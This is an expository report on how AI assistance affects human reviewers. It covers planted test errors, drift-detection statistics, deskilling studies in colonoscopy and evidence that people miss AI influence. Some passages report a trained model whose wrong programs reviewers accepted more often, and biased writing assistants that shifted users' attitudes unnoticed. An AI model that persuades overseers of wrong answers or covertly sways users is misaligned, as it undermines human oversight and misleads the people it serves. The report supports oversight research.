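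Raters over-relied on the AI even though the tutorial and a note beside the display's contents warned them that it could make mistakes. A bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, offered in a separate test, didn't prevent this either. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters with the same bonus who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts had only about a third of the unaided group's odds of being right on those sentences. Raters weren't rushing, since every display made them slower.

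### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues ran the quotations display again with 264 people, to collect enough ratings for majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unaided raters. But the unaided figure came from the first wave, whereas many of the raters in this run had practised, because anyone from the earlier waves could take part.

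In a later wave, unaided raters from the same pool had improved to 74.1% accuracy on the difficult sentences, and combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave the right answer 90.3% of the time. Practice might therefore explain about half of the two-point gain that had seemed to come from the quotations, though the waves differed in how many ratings each sentence received.

For these more practised raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference. With the fullest display, they got 70.0% of the difficult sentences right, compared with 74.1% for people working alone (p = 0.004). When the display left out the confidence score, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

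One possible reason is that deferring to the AI would have lowered practised raters' accuracy more. On these sentences, unaided raters' lead over the AI had grown from about 7 points in the second wave to nearly 14. The AI hadn't changed, so its advice was less useful to them. People could take part in several of the final experiments, so some of the unaided raters may have picked up habits from the displays. This makes the comparison less reliable than the one between the ten separate groups.

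A team would therefore need to retest a display as reviewers improve, which requires a steady supply of items with known answers.

### Why a team has to plant errors

Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI's arguments raise false acceptance from 40% to 50%. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of wrong outputs needed in each group is roughly:

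n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.5, the formula gives 385 wrong outputs per group, and a slightly more careful version gives about 390. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, getting 390 wrong outputs takes nearly 8,000 ordinary items per group. Detecting a rise of five points instead of ten would take about four times as many items.

Twenty reviewers who each handle 50 items a day would get through 8,000 items in eight working days. Establishing the correct answers may be harder, because nobody knows in advance which items are wrong, so someone would have to check every item for both groups. If the AI is wrong only once in a thousand outputs, the number of ordinary items needed rises to nearly 400,000 per group.

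Planted items solve both problems. A team prepares outputs it knows to be wrong and mixes them, unannounced, into reviewers' ordinary work. It could use real mistakes that were discovered later, insert an error into a good output, or instruct an AI to argue for a wrong answer. To measure how the AI's argument affects reviewers' judgment, the software shows the argument with a random half of these items and omits it from the rest. The software also has to intercept any planted item that a reviewer accepts, so that planted bugs never reach customers and agents never carry out planted commands.

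The team should plant correct outputs as well. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score, and the team couldn't separate a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion.

The figure of 390 is right only if every verdict is independent, which is unlikely when a few people give all of them. Suppose each group has ten reviewers who judge 39 planted errors each, and 5% of the variation in verdicts comes from lasting differences between reviewers. The 390 verdicts then provide about as much information as 134 independent ones. Having the same people judge items with and without arguments largely removes this problem, but habits from one condition can carry over to the other.

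Planted items give even less precise estimates for individual reviewers. If a reviewer accepts 8 of 20 planted errors, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If a manager ranked the team on a month of such scores, the order would mostly be due to chance.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested security officers this way for decades. Officers look at X-rays of bags all day and almost never see a bomb, so software adds images of guns, knives and explosives to some of the X-rays and records whether the officers notice them. Cormier and Fobes evaluated the technique, called threat image projection, for the US Federal Aviation Administration in the 1990s. The US Transportation Security Administration's page on *Threat Image Projection* describes it as a daily routine that tests officers, keeps them attentive and shapes their training.

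The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for these systems. The software may project a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag, or show a ready-made image of an entire bag that isn't there. The screener must get no hint that a planted image is coming or already on the screen. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the planted image. The library of ready-made bag images must be large enough that a screener is reasonably unlikely to see the same one again within 12 months. The system must store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and the authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic.

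Most of these rules would suit an AI review team with little change. A threat projected into a real bag resembles an error inserted into a genuine output, and a ready-made bag resembles an output that the team has written in full. The message after each item is harder to copy because it teaches reviewers what planted items look like, even though it also motivates them. A team that mainly wants an accurate measurement might delay it.

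Planting threats also changes how screeners behave. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that people miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to respond, and that one aim of the technique is to counteract this. That benefits an airport, but reviewers who meet planted errors every day may also be more vigilant than they would be without them, so a review team's measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

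### When reviewers can spot the plants

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 planted images taken from the airport's own machines. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others showed a scenario no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

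Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted threats on average, but the researchers think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. By a rough calculation, if screeners had recognised every unrealistic image as a plant and caught them all, they would have caught 82% of the remaining images. Real threats might be even harder to catch than those.

The same arithmetic is less forgiving for false acceptance. If reviewers recognise a share s of planted errors and always reject those:

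measured false acceptance = (1 − s) × false acceptance on unrecognised errors

Suppose the true rate has risen from 40% to 50% while reviewers have learned to recognize a fifth of the planted items. The measured rate is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the team sees no change.

How realistic a planted threat looks depends heavily on where it appears. Screeners found something unrealistic in 65% of the images where the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those where the threat was inside a bag. Errors in long, complicated outputs may likewise be harder to recognise as plants than errors in short ones. But if a team puts all its plants in long outputs, reviewers will learn to relax on the short ones.

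Planted errors can be useful for comparisons even when they are imperfect. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test. A review team could likewise compare two displays using planted errors of the same quality, as long as reviewers are equally likely to recognise them as planted under both. The team should be more cautious about quoting the share of planted errors that reviewers miss as the share of real errors that get through.

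### When the planted errors are the wrong kind

Planted errors that reviewers can't recognize as plants can still be a poor guide to how often reviewers miss real ones, because the AI's real mistakes may be more convincing. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, reviewers accepted 29.6% of the original model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's, on the same problems. A team that built its planted items from the original model's mistakes and kept using them after the training would have underestimated false acceptance by about 18 percentage points. Planted items therefore need replacing whenever the model changes.

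The team can check whether planted errors resemble real ones by occasionally auditing ordinary outputs. Experts establish the correct answers for a random sample, and the team compares how often reviewers accepted the real errors and the planted ones. If the AI errs on 5% of outputs, auditing 1,000 would turn up about 50 errors, enough to measure the rate at which reviewers accept real errors to within about 14 percentage points. That's too imprecise to detect a gradual rise in the rate, but it would reveal planted errors that are far too easy to catch.

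When the AI's errors are rare, even a few mistakes in the audit's answer key can distort the results a lot. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 outputs, and the experts find all 50 but also mark 19 (2%) of the 950 correct outputs as wrong. If reviewers accept 40% of the real errors and 90% of the correct outputs, they will appear to accept 54% of the errors, which makes them look more gullible than they are. It would therefore be worth having another expert recheck every supposed error that reviewers accepted.

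### Questions with no answer key

Some outputs can't be planted as test items because nobody knows whether they are right. Jain and colleagues expect expert answer keys to become harder to collect as models improve, and they suspect areas such as moral reasoning may already lack them.

Researchers can imitate this situation by making an answerable question hard for the reviewer. Wen and colleagues gave reviewers three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, while the people who produced the answer key had no time limit. Teams can also save outputs whose correctness will be known later, such as a forecast or a diagnosis that a biopsy will settle.

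But a hurried reviewer can still check some of the AI's claims against the passage, while a reviewer facing a question that no expert can settle may have to rely mostly on the AI's argument. The AI's answer could therefore sway the second reviewer more than any test with known answers would suggest.

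## Tracking a review team's decisions over time

A single test with planted items measures how often reviewers accept wrong outputs during the weeks it runs. A team that keeps planting items and saves the results can also look for decision drift, a gradual change in how a reviewer or team decides comparable items. Most review software already stores much of the data this requires.

### What the records can reveal

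| Record | What a change could reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Reviewers have moved their bar | The outputs got better or worse |
| Override rate (share of the AI's verdicts that reviewers change) | Reviewers trust the AI more or less | The AI's accuracy changed |
| Agreement with the AI on items where reviewers can't see its verdict | Reviewers have adopted the AI's standards | The AI's accuracy changed |
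| Time per item | Reviewers are skimming | Practice, or shorter items |
| Spread between reviewers | Everyone is following the same AI, or one person has drifted | New guidelines, or an uneven split of hard items |
| False acceptance on planted items | Reviewers miss more errors | The newer plants are harder to catch |
| Verdicts on repeated items | Standards have changed | Ordinary inconsistency |

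A team can tell whether its decisions have got worse only by using planted items, whose correct answers are known. A rising override rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are more vigilant. The evaluators in Ghana overrode GPT-4 more often over time, even though it seems to have ranked candidates better than they did.

Time per item is most useful at the extremes. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had students label tweets, some of them with a model's suggestions. The researchers discarded the labels of one student who averaged less than a second per tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. The other students took at least seven seconds per tweet.

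Reviewers may agree closely only because they all see the same AI's output. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers at Anoki, a company that generates video ads from product pages, look for scenes that get the product wrong. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.61 when they could see AI models' findings. It was 0.17 between two reviewers who worked without the findings, one of whom was new to the ads.

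### Control charts

Every rate in the table fluctuates from week to week. A control chart, a standard tool in factories, separates ordinary fluctuation from a real change:

1. Measure the normal rate, p₀, over a period when the process is working well.
2. Plot the rate each week, based on n items.
3. Draw limits three standard errors above and below the normal rate.
4. Investigate any week that falls outside them.

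limits = p₀ ± 3 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose reviewers normally accept 20% of planted wrong items and the team plants 50 a week. The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so an upper limit three standard errors above the normal rate is 37%. If the false acceptance rate rises to 35%, reviewers typically accept 17 or 18 of the 50 each week, but they must accept at least 19 to cross the limit. That happens in about 38% of weeks, so the alarm goes off after 2.6 weeks on average, or about 130 planted items.

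The chart is slow to detect a shift because it uses only one week's data at a time. Three weeks in a row at 34% would raise no alarm, although reviewers who hadn't changed would almost never produce such a run.

### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test carries evidence over from one item to the next.

1. Choose the normal rate and a rate that would be worth catching, here 20% and 35%.
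2. Give each verdict a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that verdict is under drift than normally.
3. Start at zero and add the score after every planted wrong item. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 3.

score for an acceptance = ln(0.35 / 0.20) = +0.56

score for a rejection = ln(0.65 / 0.80) = −0.21

An acceptance counts for more than a rejection because it is rarer in normal times. Here are ten planted items:

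| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | reject | accept | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Sum | 0 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.47 | 1.26 |

The floor at zero applies at items 1 and 5. Without it, a reviewer could build up a large negative total over a good year, and a later drift would go unnoticed until it had cancelled that total.

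While false acceptance is at 20%, the sum falls by about 0.05 per item on average, so it stays near its floor of zero. At 35%, it rises by 0.35 × 0.56 − 0.65 × 0.21, or about 0.06 per item. At that rate it would reach 3 after roughly 50 planted items, but the true average is closer to 40 because the floor cancels some of the losses.

### False alarms

With a threshold of 3, a reviewer who hasn't changed will set off a false alarm about once every 430 planted items. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces that to about once every 1,300 items, but the test then takes about 55 items to detect the drift to 35%.

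The test catches the drift sooner than the control chart in large part because it allows more false alarms. The chart would cross its upper limit by chance only about once in 400 weeks. If the team raised the test's threshold until its false alarms were that rare, the cumulative sum would need about 100 items to catch the drift, compared with 130 for the chart.

Running a separate sum for each reviewer multiplies the false alarms. With 20 reviewers who each get ten planted items a week, the 20 sums will together give a false alarm about every two weeks, while a real drift in one person will take about a month to show up. A single sum for the whole team would take only a day or so to catch a drift that everyone shares. But it would probably miss one reviewer going from 20% to 35%, since that raises the team's rate by less than one percentage point. Because false alarms are so common, it makes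 sense to respond to an alarm about one person by planting another batch of items before saying anything to them.

The team also needs to estimate the normal rate carefully. An estimate from 100 planted items has a margin of error of about eight points. If the true rate is 25% and the team has set the test for 20%, false alarms will come about three times as often. If the team measures the normal rate after reviewers have already drifted, the estimate will include the drift, so the team should start measuring before it introduces the AI.

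The sum in this example also detects only leniency. Detecting reviewers who become too strict requires a second sum, based on how often they reject correct planted outputs.

### Why rising agreement is ambiguous

Most teams will have far more records of ordinary approvals than results on planted items, so they will be tempted to look for drift there. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and reviewers accept 90% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. They agree with it 80% of the time. A year later, they agree with it 85% of the time. At least four stories fit:

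| | AI is right | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| The AI improved | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| The items got easier for the AI | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Reviewers learned | 80% | 99% | 30% | 85% |
| Reviewers defer more | 80% | 90% | 65% | 85% |

To rule out improvement in the AI as the explanation, the team can set aside a few hundred old outputs, along with the AI's original verdicts and arguments about them, and mix them back into the queue every few months. These outputs haven't changed, so a systematic change in the decisions about them has to come from the reviewers. The team should count changes in both directions, because people are inconsistent even when their standards hold. If 24 of 200 old outputs go from rejected to accepted and 10 go the other way, chance alone would produce a split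 that uneven only about 2% of the time. Each output should ideally go to someone who hasn't judged it before, since a reviewer who remembers an old decision may repeat it.

Agreement with the AI can rise because the items have become easier, so the team needs to compare agreement within each type of item. Suppose reviewers agree with the AI on 90% of routine outputs and 60% of difficult ones. If the routine share of the work rises from 67% to 87%, overall agreement rises from 80% to 86% even though the reviewers' judgment hasn't changed. The team can remove this effect by averaging the rates for each type with fixed weights, but only for differences between items that it recorded. As another check, the team can have two people review the same items without seeing the AI's output. They should agree with each other more often if the items really have become easier.

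A team can't tell learning from deference by re-reviewing old outputs, because both change the verdicts. To tell them apart, the team needs outputs whose correct answers are known. Reviewers accept fewer wrong outputs if they have learned and more if they are deferring to the AI. Learning isn't a reason to stop tracking decisions, since the practised raters in Jain and colleagues' study still did worse with the AI's full judgments than alone.

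### Separating harsh reviewers from hard items

Examiners pose a similar problem for schools, where a low mark can come from a weak candidate, a hard question or a harsh marker. Linacre's many-facet Rasch model (1989) estimates the three separately. *DRIVE-T* (2025), which sets out a method for choosing questions that test how well people read charts, uses a version with the examinee's proficiency, the task's difficulty and the rater's severity. Adapted to a reviewer who approves or rejects an output on several criteria, it becomes:

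log-odds of approval = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the reviewer

If an output has a quality of 1.5 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, a reviewer of average severity (0) approves it 73% of the time. A reviewer with a severity of 0.8 approves it 55% of the time.

The model estimates all three quantities from who judged which outputs, so reviewers have to judge some of the same ones. If one person handles every medical output and another every legal one, no calculation can tell a harsh reviewer from a bad batch of outputs. To track drift, the team estimates each reviewer's severity every month and uses the repeated outputs to link the months. Uto published a model of severity drift in 2022, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026).

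Adding one point to every output's quality and to every reviewer's severity leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the average level of one or the other. *DRIVE-T* sets the average severity to zero. If a team did this afresh every month, its estimates would lose any drift the reviewers shared, which is the kind an AI they all use seems most likely to cause. A team can avoid this by holding the quality of the repeated outputs fixed instead.

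A reviewer's consistency can drift as well as their severity. The original model assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi and colleagues give each rater a "discrimination", which describes how sharply their marks respond to differences in quality, and let it change smoothly as the rater works through the cases, to capture learning or fatigue. A tired reviewer who starts approving and rejecting almost at random might keep the same average severity while losing discrimination, much as sensitivity can fall while the criterion stays the same. Their model also allows each judgment to depend on the case just before it, since a mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one.

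The model has been applied to smell tests and to assessments of health-care professionals, neither of which involves AI advice. AI advice could violate the model's assumption that raters judge independently. If every reviewer reads the same persuasive argument and approves the output, the model will rate the output as good. A team could fix this by hiding the argument from some reviewers at random and adding a term to the equation for whether a reviewer saw it.

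### Drift within a few hundred items

In 2021, Beck and colleagues looked for growing deference to a model's suggestions, using technology that is now old. Their 21 students each labelled 200 tweets in two rounds, deciding whether each tweet supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against COVID-19, or was unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that retrained on their own labels during the second round.

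The researchers reasoned that students who came to trust the model would accept more of its suggestions over time. Acceptance went from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained one, so they concluded that the students had remained critical.

The averages stayed steady, but students with the retrained model diverged from one another in the second round. Agreement between students also rose in both groups with suggestions, from 0.76 to 0.81 and from 0.62 to 0.67, while it stayed flat (0.48 and 0.47) among those without. The students who saw suggestions may have been converging on the right labels or on the model's.

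We can't tell which from the study's answer key, because the 60 test tweets came from the same set the researchers used to build the model. The model's suggestions on those tweets were right at least 94% of the time, so each student got about two to four wrong ones. The model, an early one called BERT, gave a label without any argument for it.

Agarwaal and colleagues did find a reviewer who marked fewer scenes over time, but only when the AI's findings were hidden. This person reviewed 60 ads with the findings on the screen, then again about two weeks later without the findings. A second reviewer, new to the ads, reviewed them only without the findings. The table gives the share of scenes marked as getting the product wrong, in the order of the reviews without findings.

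| | First 20 ads | Middle 20 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning reviewer, findings hidden | 25% | 21% | 12% |
| New reviewer, findings hidden | 31% | 37% | 30% |
| Returning reviewer, same ads with findings | 61% | 50% | 59% |
| Majority of first-round reviewers, same ads with findings | 56% | 54% | 62% |

Reviewers with the findings marked the last 20 ads about as often as the rest, so those ads don't seem to have been cleaner. The returning reviewer's median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5, which suggests fading attention. A team that tracked only review time would also have suspected the new reviewer, whose median fell from 4.3 minutes to 2.5 but who marked just as many scenes at the end.

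This result comes from one person looking at the same ads a second time, and the researchers added the analysis after reading the results. The evidence for the fall in product marks is modest (p = 0.04).

The level line also does not show that the AI's findings kept the reviewer careful, because a reviewer who had stopped looking at the ads and just accepted most of the findings could have produced the same line. Accepting a finding took one click, which copied it into the reviewer's answer. Only 26 of the AI's 56 flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The AI's output might hide fading attention from anyone who tracks the number of marks. Planting a few false findings would be a way to check.

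### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

Most of the evidence collected over months comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when doctors who are used to this help work without it.

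Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. It turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed all of them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Doctor found an adenoma |
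|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. This resembles what Wang and Baiocchi call a negative skilling effect, though the doctors still used the AI on other days.

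The comparison with the earlier period wasn't randomised, and critics have suggested other explanations for the result. Osmani, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects some differences between the patients to remain after the adjustment, and points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives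 seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The last row of the table gives the critics some support. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found unaided a few months earlier, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. A loss of unaided skill wouldn't obviously lower detection with the AI on, whereas a change in the patients or the workload would affect detection both with and without it.

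Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. For a review team, the difference would affect the remedy, since a habit is presumably quicker to change than a lost skill is to relearn.

A comparison group would have helped. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4 points at hospitals that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. So detection can slip with no AI involved, and a hospital that compared only its own before and after could blame or credit the AI for a change that was happening everywhere. With a comparison group, the estimate becomes:

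effect of the AI = change where people use it − change where they don't

Two later studies of unaided colonoscopy found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

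| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. On average, the inexperienced doctors' final phase came well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

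The doctors studied by Pedersen and colleagues had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Reviewers who have the AI's output for only some items are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) applied a cumulative sum analysis to three years of records from a single centre where half the rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues suggest that the doctors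 may have carried skills over from the rooms with AI. They acknowledge that any such carry-over is hard to separate from the AI's direct effect, because the same doctors worked in both kinds of room.

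## Whether reviewers notice, and what their behaviour reveals

A reviewer who read the AI's argument before forming a view can only guess what they would have decided without it. This limits what can be learned by asking reviewers whether the AI influenced them, although asking would be much easier than running a trial or waiting months for a control chart to show a change.

The reviewer's confidence isn't much help either, because a persuasive argument can raise it whether or not it is sound. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could answer questions or decline to judge. Without AI, they declined 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. People who could ask an AI for advice almost never declined, and in a further study access to the advice nearly doubled reported confidence. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also became more confident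 when they saw suggestions, as did Recchia and colleagues' participants when they researched wrong answers online.

### Asking people what influenced them

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while an AI suggested how to continue their text. The suggestions favoured one side, and a survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved toward it. Most didn't notice the bias or its influence. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced." The same suggestions had less influence when shown as static text, so part of the effect came from people writing the AI's points into their own essays. Review tools that draft the reviewer's comments might have a similar effect.

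Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared what people found helpful with what had changed their ratings. They had 278 people rate four products from a description, again after reading either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and a third time after reading the other. Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. In about two-thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to whichever of the two, reviews or summary, had moved their ratings further. In 28% of cases they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had moved their ratings more, and in about 5% they did the reverse.

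Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the AI's influence. Participants' lopsided mistakes are weaker evidence for this than they look. Participants ranked the reviews above the AI summary 84% of the time, and someone who always ranks the reviews first can err in only one direction. People can also be influenced by a source they consider unhelpful. But the results suggest that a low opinion of the AI does little to protect people from its influence. The Greek teachers also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, yet corrected its harsh marks less.

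Noticing the influence may not be enough to resist it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested an AI that tailored its advice to the person. When the AI drew on their personal circumstances, participants tended to notice, and they acknowledged its influence, but they still moved toward its view. Their self-reports partly matched how far they moved, since people who rated their own expertise low reported more influence and also moved more.

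Reviewers may report more when asked specific questions than when asked a general one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asked participants after each case whether the AI had affected their thinking in any of eight ways. Those who had seen a recommended treatment were more likely than those who had seen other kinds of advice to say that the AI gave them an initial plan and that it made them second-guess their plan (p = 0.019 for both). A team can use such answers to learn where the AI influenced a reviewer's reasoning, but not whether the reviewer would have decided differently without it.

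### Confidence in code with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied whether people notice their own lapses when they supervise an AI agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some knew when they were skimping on checks, usually because the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. Others realised only when something went wrong, and one recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it." Interviewees also described staying busy without evaluating anything, such as by repeatedly telling the agent to fix whatever hadn't worked until the program ran.

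For the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a programming agent. On two tasks, the agent's code was correct. On two, it had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail. On the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke one stated requirement but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

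The software logged what participants typed, ran and opened. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only about 0.2 points higher when they had fixed the defect. A team that sent only low-confidence work for a second review would have caught at most 9 of the 43 failures.

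Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and not the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves high did not clearly check more than people who rated themselves low. Participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so some may have decided they had been thorough because they had found a bug.

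The experiment shows that people can miss errors without feeling unsure. It doesn't show how far the agent shifted their judgment, because no group reviewed the same code without the agent.

### Where the checking broke down

Participants rarely relied on the supplied tests alone. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in checking each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
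|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages.

In one task, the agent had to add up customers' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks like these last two.

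In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. In five, they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks and saw how their first-round solutions had done before starting the second. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They went beyond the supplied tests about as often (92% and 91% of tasks), but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. A log of only whether people had checked would not have shown this improvement. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

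### Time, evidence and edits as warning signs

Time was one of the clearest signals. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Some of the extra five minutes presumably went to repairing the defect after finding it, so careful checking alone adds less time than that.

Comparing times across different tasks would be misleading. Participants spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task and fixed the defect 75% of the time. They spent 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times but fixed a defect in it only 8% of the time. Comparing a reviewer's time on an item with their own usual time on similar items makes more sense.

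Participants also spent more time not typing on the tasks they got right, 62.2% of the time against 42.5% on the others. They may have been reading or thinking, but one person said in an interview that they scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked, which would look much the same in a keystroke log. Participants' eyes seemed to move less on successful tasks, but this difference wasn't reliable when the researchers compared each person's successful tasks with that same person's unsuccessful ones. Heart activity and breathing did not distinguish the tasks people got right from those they got wrong.

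A very short review time is still a good reason for concern, since a reviewer who approves a thirty-page report in ten seconds can't have read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer judged well. Wen and colleagues' readers spent just as long on the trained model's answers yet accepted more of the wrong ones, and GPT-4's written reasoning slowed the tutors down and misled them more.

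Records of which evidence a reviewer opened have a similar limit. A reviewer who never opened the source an AI cited can't have checked the citation against it. But a reviewer who opened it may still have misread it, or the AI may have picked the one source that supported its answer.

The number of edits is harder to interpret, because a reviewer may leave an output alone when it is good, when they haven't checked it, or when changing it is tedious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A tool that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written reason for every rejection could reduce edits even if reviewers notice just as many errors. Frequent edits don't prove good judgment either, because each change may fix an error or create one, as with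 the economics teaching assistants.

A team can use these signals to choose which decisions to send for a blinded second review. It also needs to include a random sample of decisions that look careful, because otherwise it can't tell how often an AI misleads careful reviewers.

### Whether warnings help

In the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Jain and colleagues' warnings that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent over-reliance either.

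Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had more success. Participants played clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with help from an AI that consistently made one kind of mistake, then 25 alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

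Emphasising that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected people better than emphasising that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias that people carried over into their own decisions. In the last of the three experiments, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it. A reminder to look closely suited this task because anyone who did so could classify the samples. It would probably help less against a persuasive argument on a question the reviewer can't settle.

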